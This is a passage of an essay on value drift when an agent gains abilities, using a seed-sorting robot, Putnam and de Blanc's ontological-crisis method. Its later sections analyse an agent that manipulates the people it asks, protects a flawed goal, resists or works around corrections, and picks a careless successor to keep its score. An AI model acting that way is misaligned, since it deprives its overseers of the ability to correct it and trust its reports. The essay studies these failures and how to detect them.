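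The tools people had when they set the goal are a more natural choice, because the buyer's request already relied on the laboratory. This standard also stays the same when the agent gains an ability. The main objection to it comes from Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam imagines a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes' day could have told from gold, but that we easily can. If the tests of the time fixed what the Greek word for gold meant, Archimedes would have been right to call the metal gold.

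Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been wrong to call the odd piece of metal gold. By "gold" Archimedes meant anything with the same hidden structure as ordinary pieces of gold, even though he didn't know what that structure was. If he watched us melt the odd piece and it separated into two metals, he could conclude, without learning any modern chemistry, that it might not be gold.

Putnam is very likely right about gold. But he adds that two samples belong to one kind if they share the *important* properties, and that which properties are important depends on people's interests. People are usually interested in what a metal is made of, but with seeds they may be interested in flavor, yield or next year's crop, so even his theory depends on what people care about. His argument also relies on showing Archimedes the results of experiments that nobody in Archimedes' day could have performed,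 so it draws on tools from outside Archimedes' own practice.

If people can use any tool the agent could give them, the standard includes this kind of help. Demski lists several similar proposals, though most improve people's thinking rather than their instruments. In *debate*, AI systems argue with each other and people judge who won. *Iterated amplification* is based on the answer a person would give with help from other people, who have the same kind of help themselves. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is what we would think if we were smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together.

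But this help grows with the agent, because each new ability can only add to the tools it could offer, as long as it keeps its old abilities. On this standard, people's repertoire therefore grows whenever the agent's does, and its classes may split. The human standard was supposed to stop the agent's abilities from affecting what its goals mean, but in this version they still can.

If the agent could build any physically possible instrument, the people it equipped would have nearly the same repertoire as an idealized agent. They would face the same million kinds of jar, and some of the tools would change what they wanted. A new problem is that the agent whose work they are judging could choose which tools to build first and how to explain the results.

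### Wheat that fails after three generations

Suppose an agent breeds a strain of wheat that grows normally for three generations, but the third generation's seeds never sprout. No test that people now run on wheat distinguishes the strain from ordinary wheat.

Something similar has happened in a laboratory. In *NBS1 plays a synergistic role with telomerase in the maintenance of telomeres*, Najdekrova and Siroky (2012) bred thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study, with two genes disabled. One gene makes an enzyme that rebuilds the protective ends of chromosomes, and the other helps to repair DNA. Plants with only one of the genes disabled stayed fertile for all six generations of the experiment, but those with both disabled had severe defects within three generations, and the seeds of the sixth didn't germinate.

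Such faults can be harder to see in plants than in animals. *Responses to Telomere Erosion in Plants* (Amiard, Da Ines and colleagues, 2014) reports that plants can develop and reproduce with a great deal of damage to their genomes. Najdekrova and Siroky could still find the fault in the cress by measuring the chromosome ends, which had shrunk to as little as 600 units of DNA, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in normal plants. The wheat is a harder case because nobody yet has such a test for its fault.

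Each version of the human standard gives a verdict on whether the strain is in the same class as ordinary wheat. Two of the verdicts depend on how long people have:

| Whose repertoire | With one season to decide | With at least four seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | Same class | Different classes |
| People with the tools they had when they set the goal | Same class | Different classes |
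| People with any tool the agent could give them | Different classes | Different classes |

Even unaided people can sow the wheat, save the seed and sow again until the line fails. They don't normally test wheat this way, but a repertoire includes everything people *can* do. So with enough time, people can detect the difference under every version. An agent that counts wheat as good whenever it passes the usual tests uses a narrower standard than any of the three versions.

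A buyer who has to accept or reject the wheat this spring can't wait four seasons. If we count only the actions people can finish before deciding, the strain is as good as ordinary wheat, whether people work unaided or with their existing tools. By either standard, the agent has done everything the buyer asked. But the strain is not as good if people can use the agent's tools, because an agent that understood the fault well enough to breed it into the wheat could presumably build a quick test for it.

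Even a patient person may be unable to finish the experiment with oaks, because they take decades to produce acorns, and whoever planted the first generation would probably not live to see the fourth generation fail. A forestry service could finish it, which is another reason to count what people can do together.

Putting the strain in its own class doesn't determine how bad it is. Farmers who save seed every year already care about later generations, so they would surely reject it. Farmers who buy fresh seed every spring may have no habit that bears on the question. They might be indifferent, or they might be horrified to learn that wheat could die out.

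A review published with Wentworth's post suggests a formal way to carry people's values over to an agent with a better model. People's own model has a fixed list of states, and a function *r* gives each of them a value. A mapping *ι* assigns every state *s* in the better model to one of the states in people's model, and the value of *s* is

*r*(*ι*(*s*)).

Every state then has a value, so no ontological crisis occurs. But if people's model has only one state for "wheat that sprouts", the failing strain gets the same value as ordinary wheat. If their model includes harvests several years ahead, the strain can get a lower one. The mapping preserves the distinctions people already make but can't add new ones.

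The same review asks how an agent with a person's values and initial beliefs could do any better than the person. The proposed answer is that the agent can act and observe in ways the person can't. An agent is therefore most useful when it does or observes things people can't, but a standard based on people's abilities gives it the least guidance in those cases.

### What people can check, and which people

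A great advantage of defining "good" by people's existing abilities is that the builders can give the robot a new sensor every year without reconsidering what the word means. They can also check its work by planting a few seeds from each jar it approves.

Checking is harder when people depend on the agent's tools, but they can compare those tools with things they can already do. If the agent offered a quick test for the failing wheat, farmers could test some samples, sow them for four seasons and see whether the predictions were right. Demski argues that people need grounds to believe that the agent's estimates track the truth, and that agreement with their own estimates is not enough. An agent that aimed only at agreement could succeed by fooling them. People might reasonably trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are over their own, and could come to trust an AI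 in a similar way.

Fixing a value's meaning by what people can do keeps the meaning stable, but it leaves out harms that people can't yet detect. Around 1930, refrigerator makers wanted a harmless coolant. Chlorofluorocarbons seemed ideal because they didn't burn and weren't poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. If the tests of 1930 fixed what "harmless" meant, the coolant was what the makers had wanted. But most of them would probably have said that they wanted something harmless and were mistaken about what they got.

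It is also unclear whose abilities count. Putnam notes that most people who want a gold wedding ring can't test for gold, and rely on others who can. He calls this a *division of linguistic labor* and compares words like "gold" to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, unlike a hammer. If we count the abilities of a whole community, we don't have to choose between a bride's abilities and a jeweler's, because both want to be able to identify the same rings.

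Pooling abilities doesn't help when people want different things. A farmer who saves seed would hate the failing wheat, but a company that sells seed might see an opportunity. In 1998 an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a method for making crops produce sterile seeds, which would have stopped farmers from replanting them. Even if both sides agreed about which seeds would sprout, the agent would still have to know whose goal it was serving.

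### Peirce's later species

Peirce would have objected to letting human abilities limit meaning. He held that reality doesn't depend on what "any finite number of men" may think about it. Even if people perversely accepted a false opinion for as long as humanity lasted, it would still be false, and the later species he imagined would eventually find that out.

His rule about possible differences of practice doesn't mention human beings either. If a later species' practice can count, so can an artificial agent's. Once the agent can distinguish the failing wheat from ordinary wheat, "this line will die out" means something different from "this line will continue", even if no person could ever tell which was true.

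Peirce expected different investigators to converge. His example is the speed of light, which people had measured by several independent methods, including one that used the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. The results differed at first but moved closer together as each method improved. We can expect investigators to converge in the same way on whether a strain of wheat will fail. It is much less clear that they would converge on how bad the failure is. Intelligent beetles that ate only fresh wheat seeds might agree with us about every fact of germination and not mind that the seeds were dead.

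So his argument works well against a human-only standard for facts but does little against a human standard for values. His argument is compatible with a human standard for values if anyone's actions, including the agent's, can establish that a difference exists, while people decide how much it matters. An agent that followed this rule would tell the farmers about the fault instead of assuming that their word "good" covered the failing strain. But it couldn't report every difference it found, so it would need some idea of what they were likely to care about.

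### When the agent changes what people can do

People's abilities also change, and the agent may cause the change. Suppose it supplies fresh seed so cheaply that after a few decades no farmer saves seed or knows how to. When people can no longer perform an action, classes that only that action distinguished can merge. If the standard is what people can do at present, the failing wheat may end up in the same class as ordinary wheat. The agent would then meet the standard more easily, although the wheat was no better.

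The robot that threw away its soaking equipment would have benefited in the same way, but here people lose the ability. Demski discusses a more general danger, which he calls the hard problem of *wireheading*, that an agent may manipulate people's values to make them easier to satisfy. (The easy problem is to stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward signal.) The agent wouldn't have to intend the change. Cheap seed is convenient, so farmers might stop saving their own without any pressure.

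Fixing the standard at the date when people set the goal removes this temptation, but it ignores what people learn later. Few hospitals would want a machine that still used the word "dead" as doctors did before ventilators. If the agent invents a test for the failing wheat and farmers start using it to reject the strain, the meaning of "good" should presumably change too. Somebody then has to decide when to update the standard, and be able to tell whether people have learned something or been manipulated.

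Adding to people's abilities is usually safer than replacing those abilities. People who gain a tool and keep their old skills can still draw every distinction they drew before, so they can notice if they start to rank familiar things differently. The tool may change what they want. But farmers who adopt the agent's test and keep saving some of their own seed will discover a failing strain within a few years, even if the test misses it.

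## Carrying a value through a gain in ability

Suppose the builders are about to teach the robot to soak seeds, and they want "good" to still mean something sensible afterwards. The five steps below are one way to do this. Several of the works discussed so far supply parts of the procedure, but none contains all of it.

1. Record the old classes, their values and the reasons for them. The robot has two classes: sound-looking jars, worth 10, and mouldy jars, worth 0. The builders should also write down how common each kind of jar is and what they want the seeds for, because nobody can work this out later from the robot's numbers.
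2. Predict the splits. Add soaking to the table, try it in sequence with the old actions, and see which classes divide. The builders should also look for new outcomes, such as a tray of seedlings, that have no value yet.
3. Choose a reference repertoire. The robot's present actions don't mark the difference between live and dead seeds, and an idealized agent's mark far too many others, so the builders' own actions are the most useful standard here. They can plant seeds, so they may already have a ranking that the robot lacks.
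4. Assign a value to each new class.
5. Test the choices that result before the robot acts on them.

The record in step 1 should be one that later discoveries can't make false. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that records advice this way. The agent doesn't know about some of its possible actions, or about some features of its surroundings, and learns of them from an expert. The expert may say that a different action would have been better a moment ago, perhaps because of something the agent has never heard of, such as a gene that makes a drug harmful to one patient. The agent therefore records only that the other action is better in *some* state that fits its description of that moment, which stays true however many states the description later turns out to cover. The builders could likewise record that sound-looking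 jars are worth 10 on average, not that every such jar is worth 10.

### Dividing the old value

Let *a* be the value of a jar of live seeds and *b* the value of a jar of dead seeds that look sound. As before, 80% of sound-looking jars are live and the old class was worth 10, so

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 10.

Many pairs satisfy this, including (10, 10) and (12.5, 0), but one more number is enough to choose between them. If a dead jar is worth *k* times as much as a live one, then *b* = *ka*, and

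*a* = 10 / (0.8 + 0.2*k*).

With *k* = 0, live jars are worth 12.5. With *k* = 0.5, live jars are worth about 11.1 and dead ones about 5.6. With *k* = 1, both are worth 10.

The equation assumes that 10 was the right average. Perhaps the builders chose 10 because they believed that every sound-looking jar would sprout. In that case they should value live jars at 10 and dead jars at 0, which makes an untested jar worth only 8. The robot was therefore wrong whenever it took an untested jar over one worth 9 for certain. So the builders have to decide whether they are dividing the old value between live and dead jars or correcting it.

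The easiest way to set the new values is to give both kinds of jar the old value. This preserves all the robot's old choices and requires no further information, but the two values need not be equal. When a new act divides a state, Karni and Vierø require the probabilities of the parts to add up to the old one, whereas utilities are constrained only by the average. So *k* can be anything from zero upwards, or even negative if dead seeds do harm.

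Ranking the jars by the reason for the old value is usually better. If the builders want seeds to plant, a jar of dead seeds is worth 0 and a jar of live ones 12.5. If they could also sell a jar of dead seeds as bird food for 2, a live jar would be worth (10 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 12. They can also use the reason to rank jars that nobody had in mind when the number was chosen. But a reason can leave some cases unsettled. Wanting "seeds to plant" doesn't determine the value of a strain of wheat that sprouts normally but dies out three generations later.

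Where the reason doesn't settle a case, someone has to ask the people concerned. Asking can create a preference, as with Dennett's customer and the number of beans, and if the agent does the asking, its own values can also influence the answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent without any values would have no motive to do anything, including learn. It must therefore already value something while it learns what to value, and if it learns while working, its present values have many chances to influence the result. Suppose keeping seeds alive takes effort that counts against the robot's score. It would get a higher score by its old numbers if the builders said that dead seeds were fine, so it has a motive to show them the plumpest dead seeds in the store. The builders should therefore choose the questions and the samples themselves.

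The robot can also avoid choices that depend on the split. If a fraction *s* of the sound-looking jars are live, such a jar is worth *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b* on average. While *s* stays at 0.8, every pair that satisfies the equation gives the same average. Suppose switching off a dehumidifier would save 1 per jar but cut the live share to 60%. With (10, 10), switching it off raises the score from 10 to 11. With (12.5, 0), it lowers the score to 0.6 × 12.5 + 1 = 8.5. The robot should leave the machine on until somebody tells it which pair is right. This stopgap works only while a neutral option exists. If the dehumidifier breaks and a repair costs 1 per jar, the robot has to favor one pair or the other, because (12.5, 0) makes the repair worthwhile and (10, 10) doesn't.

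### Why caution can backfire

*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes combining several of these methods. An AI would extend people's values using their preferences about *how* to extend them, such as a liking for consistency, simplicity or analogies with their other values. It would check with people at first and later continue without them. If several extensions still seemed acceptable, it would use a conservative mix of them all.

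It matters a great deal how one does the mixing. An obvious conservative rule is to score each plan under both (10, 10) and (12.5, 0) and go by the lower score. Suppose the robot has a sound-looking jar and could exchange it for one worth 9. Keeping the jar without testing it scores 10 under both pairs. Soaking a few seeds first, and exchanging the jar if they are dead, scores 11.8 under (12.5, 0), but only

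0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8

under (10, 10). So the robot refuses to soak the seeds, even if the test is free. Yet if somebody soaked them anyway and they were dead, the robot would exchange the jar, because the lower score for a dead jar is 0. It avoids the test because it knows how it would react to the result.

Averaging the two pairs gives (11.25, 5), which still satisfies the equation. A robot with these values would soak the seeds, since the plan scores 0.8 × 11.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 10.8. Averaging is only a guess about what the builders want, but it doesn't lead the robot to avoid finding out.

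The builders should therefore use their reason for wanting seeds to settle the cases it can, answer questions about the rest, and have the robot avoid choices that depend on the difference while it waits for answers. Inheritance is the right answer when somebody has checked that people don't care about the difference.

### De Blanc's method of translation

De Blanc's method for ontological crises is meant to automate step 4. It maps each state of the new world model to a state of the old one and gives the new state the old state's value. The mapping, φ, can be probabilistic. If φ maps a new state to either of two old states with equal probability, the new state gets the average of their values.

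De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models behave, not on the states' names. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should match them nearly exactly. A good φ lets each model stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, look up the action's effect there, and translate the result back with a second mapping, which de Blanc calls φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse.

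The measure of error is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

This is zero when the two match, and infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. Write *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ for the old and new tables of what action *x* does, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ for the tables of what the agent observes in each state. The method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

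Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹),

where the sum runs over all the actions, and each *D* adds up the divergences of a table's columns. (The formula as de Blanc printed it multiplies each observation table by one matrix too many, so the sizes don't fit. The description in words gives the version above.)

De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. Most people would say it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it thought, but finds any other answer counterintuitive.

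A computer program started from random mappings and improved them little by little. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half the time each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent goes to the right end, as it should. This was a fairly easy case, because the goal was a place that the agent could recognize on sight. If the goal had been the second place from the left, the same mapping would have given place 2 a value of 1 and place 3 a value of about 0.5, and it isn't obvious that anyone would want that. Also, translating the middle place into the old model and back gives the middle place only about 28% of the time. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and notes that the computation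 isn't practical for large models.

### An action that the old model doesn't contain

The formula compares what each action does in the old model with what it does in the new one. Soaking has a table only in the robot's new model, so the formula gives no value for it. The calculation below extends de Blanc's method to the seeds.

One method compares only the actions that both models share, which leaves out soaking. For simplicity, suppose that the robot always registers a jar's appearance and weight, and that none of its old actions changes what is in the jar. The old model has two states, sound and mouldy, while the new one has live, dead and mouldy. The mapping that fits best sends both live and dead seeds to "sound", so both get a value of 10.

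This is inheritance again, but this time nobody chose it. The search worked correctly. Live and dead seeds behave identically under the shared actions, so those actions provide no basis for φ to treat them differently. Mapping dead seeds to "mouldy" would separate them from live ones, but it would also predict mould in jars that look sound, which makes the error infinite under the formula.

The formula does give one warning, an error that can't reach zero. "Sound" has to translate back into some mixture of live and dead, and even the best mixture, half and half, leaves an error of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, for each shared action. Half and half is best even though 80% of the jars are live, because the formula counts each state once, however common it is. A designer who saw the leftover error could take it as a sign that the new model draws a distinction the old one lacked, but couldn't tell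 from the error's size whether anyone should care about that distinction.

The designer could instead add soaking to the old model, as an action that turns a sound jar into a rooted one with probability 0.8 and a rootless one with probability 0.2. This gives the formula all the tables it needs, but "rooted" and "rootless" are new states in the old model, and someone has to decide what they are worth, which the method was supposed to determine.

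### Agents that rebuild themselves

The robot might change its own equipment or design a successor without waiting for its builders. It will judge any such plan by some standard of its own, and a well-known argument holds that this will preserve its goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost any sufficiently advanced system will protect its utility function from modification. A version with a different goal would serve the present goal less well, so the system has a reason to prevent the change. An agent that loves books, for example, wouldn't want to become one that burns them.

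Omohundro's talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, as when an agent values the time during which its stored utility function equals zero. A function might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting the parts it never expects to use. And an agent might openly adopt a taste for revenge to deter others from harming it. Omohundro also expects systems to write their goals down explicitly before they start rebuilding themselves. That would help if the builders had left the goal implicit in complicated code, but the seed robot already has an explicit goal, which assigns 10 to a jar that looks sound.

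Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step.

An agent that scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment does best by adopting a function that gives everything the maximum score. For example, a chess-playing program discovers a bug in its text interface, types in a command that sets its utility permanently to 1, and loses all interest in chess. Another kind of agent uses its current function but doesn't take into account that a modified version of itself will choose differently. It is therefore indifferent to modifications and may wreck itself by accident.

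Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that both judges outcomes by its current utility function and predicts how its modified self would behave. They prove that if this agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version will choose just as well by the original function. The theorem requires that neither the agent's utilities nor its predictions depend on the modifications themselves. It covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later version may have bad plans for situations that never come up.

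Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), an agent that abandons its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it.

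In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up a necessary means to it. Southan answers that the paper claims only that an AI wouldn't be irrational in changing its goals, not that it *will* change them. The critic seems right about anyone who cares today how the wall will look tomorrow, and Everitt and colleagues stipulate that their safe agent cares in this way. Such an agent protects its goal because of a particular design, which its builders may or may not choose.

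### A protected goal that lets the seeds die

Even the safe design doesn't help with a split. Everitt and colleagues don't consider gains in ability, and the actions their agent can take in the world never change. But we can ask what a robot built to their specification would do if it had to choose between two successors.

Suppose both successors can detect and control whether seeds stay alive. The careful one keeps every seed alive at a cost of 1 per jar. The careless one spends nothing, and all the seeds in its store die but still look sound.

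| Successor | Old value (10 for any sound-looking jar) | Builders' value (12.5 for live, 0 for dead) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 − 1 = 9 | 12.5 − 1 = 11.5 |
| Careless | 10 | 0 |

The robot chooses the careless successor, and the store ends up full of dead seeds. This happens even though the robot predicted the successor's behavior correctly and judged it by its current utility function, as the theorem requires, and its goal survived intact.

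Everitt and colleagues warn that safety against self-modification is little comfort if the original utility function is bad. But here the function worked well enough at first. While the robot could only look and weigh, four in five sound-looking jars were alive whatever it did, and 10 was the right average. The number became dangerous when the robot became able to change that proportion.

Goal protection also makes the mistake harder to correct. An agent of the safe kind will resist when its designers try to replace a utility function they got wrong. If the robot inherits (10, 10) and the builders later explain that dead seeds are worthless, it will treat their correction as a threat to sound-looking jars. Having the robot update its utility function as it learns doesn't solve this. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

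The builders could instead give the robot a fixed goal of following whatever ranking they currently endorse. The robot would protect this goal, but it would also have a motive to influence their ranking, which is Armstrong's problem. The safest course is to settle the new values before the robot can rebuild itself.

### Whether a foreseen ability adds anything

There is a good argument that a gain in ability can't unsettle a value if the agent foresees the gain. Suppose the robot can already order a soaking tray and fit it. A repertoire includes sequences of actions, so the robot's repertoire already contains "order the tray, fit it, soak some seeds, wait, look". That sequence has different outcomes for live and dead seeds, so jars of live seeds and jars of dead seeds were in different classes before the tray arrived, and fitting it doesn't split any class.

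The argument generalizes. Let *g* be an action that gives an agent a new ability *b*, and suppose *g* doesn't affect the thing under test. If *b* has different outcomes in two states, then so does *g* followed by *b*, and the agent could already carry out that sequence before it gained *b*. Everitt and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but their model seems to support it, because choosing one's next policy is just another action in the model. The argument also fits Peirce's remark about the stone on the sea floor, at least if the people who may fish it up tomorrow only need to buy a dredge to do so.

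The argument is correct about the classes, provided the agent can acquire the ability and the delay doesn't spoil the test. If the tray takes two years to arrive and all the seeds die in the meantime, ordering it won't show which are alive now. But the argument doesn't solve the problem of value, because the robot's utility function still assigns 10 to every sound-looking jar. The gap just opened earlier, when the robot became able to order a tray rather than when it fitted one. So the builders should carry out the five steps when an ability comes within the agent's reach, which may be long before the agent uses it.

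The argument also doesn't apply to abilities that somebody else controls. The program whose goal was to keep itself running could copy itself only after an administrator gave it permission. It could perhaps have asked, but if the administrator would have refused, no sequence of its own actions would have led to a copy.

### Abilities the agent has never conceived of

The argument is weakest for abilities the agent has never thought of, since it can hardly plan to order a tray if it has no idea that soaking seeds would reveal anything. *MDPs with Unawareness* includes an "explore" action that sometimes reveals a new action, which can be used to examine this case. The chance of a discovery can depend on how long the agent has been looking. Someone searching a new phone for the power button should grow more hopeful as they rule out places, while someone searching for a mathematical proof may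 reasonably grow less hopeful over time.

In one example, *MDPs with Unawareness* gives the agent every possible advantage. The world has a single state. The agent knows that there are exactly two actions, knows one of them, and knows that the other would bring a bigger reward. It is missing only the action itself. If its *t*-th attempt at exploring succeeds with probability 1/(*t* + 1)², the chance that it is still ignorant after *t* attempts is

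(*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1)).

The probability that the agent has not yet found the action is 75% after one attempt, about 55% after ten, and just over 50% after a thousand. It keeps falling toward 50% but never reaches it, so there is an even chance that the agent will explore forever without finding the action.

The agent may never find the action if its chances of success on successive attempts add up to a finite total, as they do in this example, where 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … comes to about 0.64. If the chance were 1/(*t* + 1) instead, the total would grow without limit, and the probability that the agent was still ignorant after *t* attempts would be only 1/(*t* + 1). It would therefore find the action sooner or later, although it might take a very long time. An agent that tries the controls of a helicopter at random, from a finite list of settings, has the same chance on every attempt and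 learns much faster.

A defender of the argument from foreseen abilities could still say that the seed robot's repertoire contains the sequence "explore, then try on this jar whatever turns up". If exploring has any chance of leading the robot to discover soaking, this sequence is slightly more likely to produce roots from live seeds than from dead ones. That difference puts the two kinds of jar in different classes if probabilities have to match exactly.

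This reply proves too much, because by the same reasoning any difference that a discoverable action could reveal would already separate two classes. All million kinds of jar that an idealized agent could tell apart would then count as separate classes. The standard was supposed to depend on what the agent can do now, but it would depend on what the agent might later discover. An outsider who knows about soaking could draw up the resulting table, but the robot could not, so it could not consider which column it preferred. This is another reason to count only the sequences an agent knows how to choose, which makes discovering soaking a gain in ability.

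Nobody can predict what splits an ability will cause before anyone has conceived of it, so step 2 fails and the method depends mostly on step 1. The robot can't use the number 10 to interpret a test that its builders never imagined, but it can use the reason "we want these seeds in order to plant them." If it keeps that reason, it can consult it when it finds that some sound-looking jars grow roots and others don't.

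### Failures and their signs

The procedure can fail in several ways, and most of them leave some trace in what the agent does:

| What has gone wrong | What an observer might see |
|---|---|
| Nobody predicted a split | One action has different results on jars that the robot treats as alike |
| The new classes inherited the old number and nobody checked it | The robot ignores a free test, but takes it for a tiny payment |
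| A conservative rule makes information look harmful | The robot pays to avoid a test |
| The change damaged an old preference | The robot chooses differently between two old options when nothing new is on offer |
| The mix of jars has changed | Soaked samples are no longer 80% live |
| The agent is protecting a mistake | It resists or works around corrections |
| The agent has influenced the people it asks | Their answers change when somebody else asks |

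Some of these signs appear only if somebody looks for them. Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe whose ritual seems to make the sun rise with a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras for the money, some of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. The governor could see that his policy had failed because his beliefs couldn't explain the extra snakes. The tribe is in what Halpern and colleagues call a *steady state*, where the action that looks best to the agent produces only evidence that its beliefs already explain.

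The cobra example also shows that other people's new abilities can separate two things that a value had treated as one. The number of dead cobras was a fair measure of the city's safety until somebody worked out how to farm cobras.

A robot that gives 10 to both live and dead seeds is in the tribe's position. It has no reason to soak any seeds, so it never learns that they are dying, and every jar it inspects looks as sound as it expected. The builders can't learn this from its reports, so they have to soak seeds from a few jars themselves.
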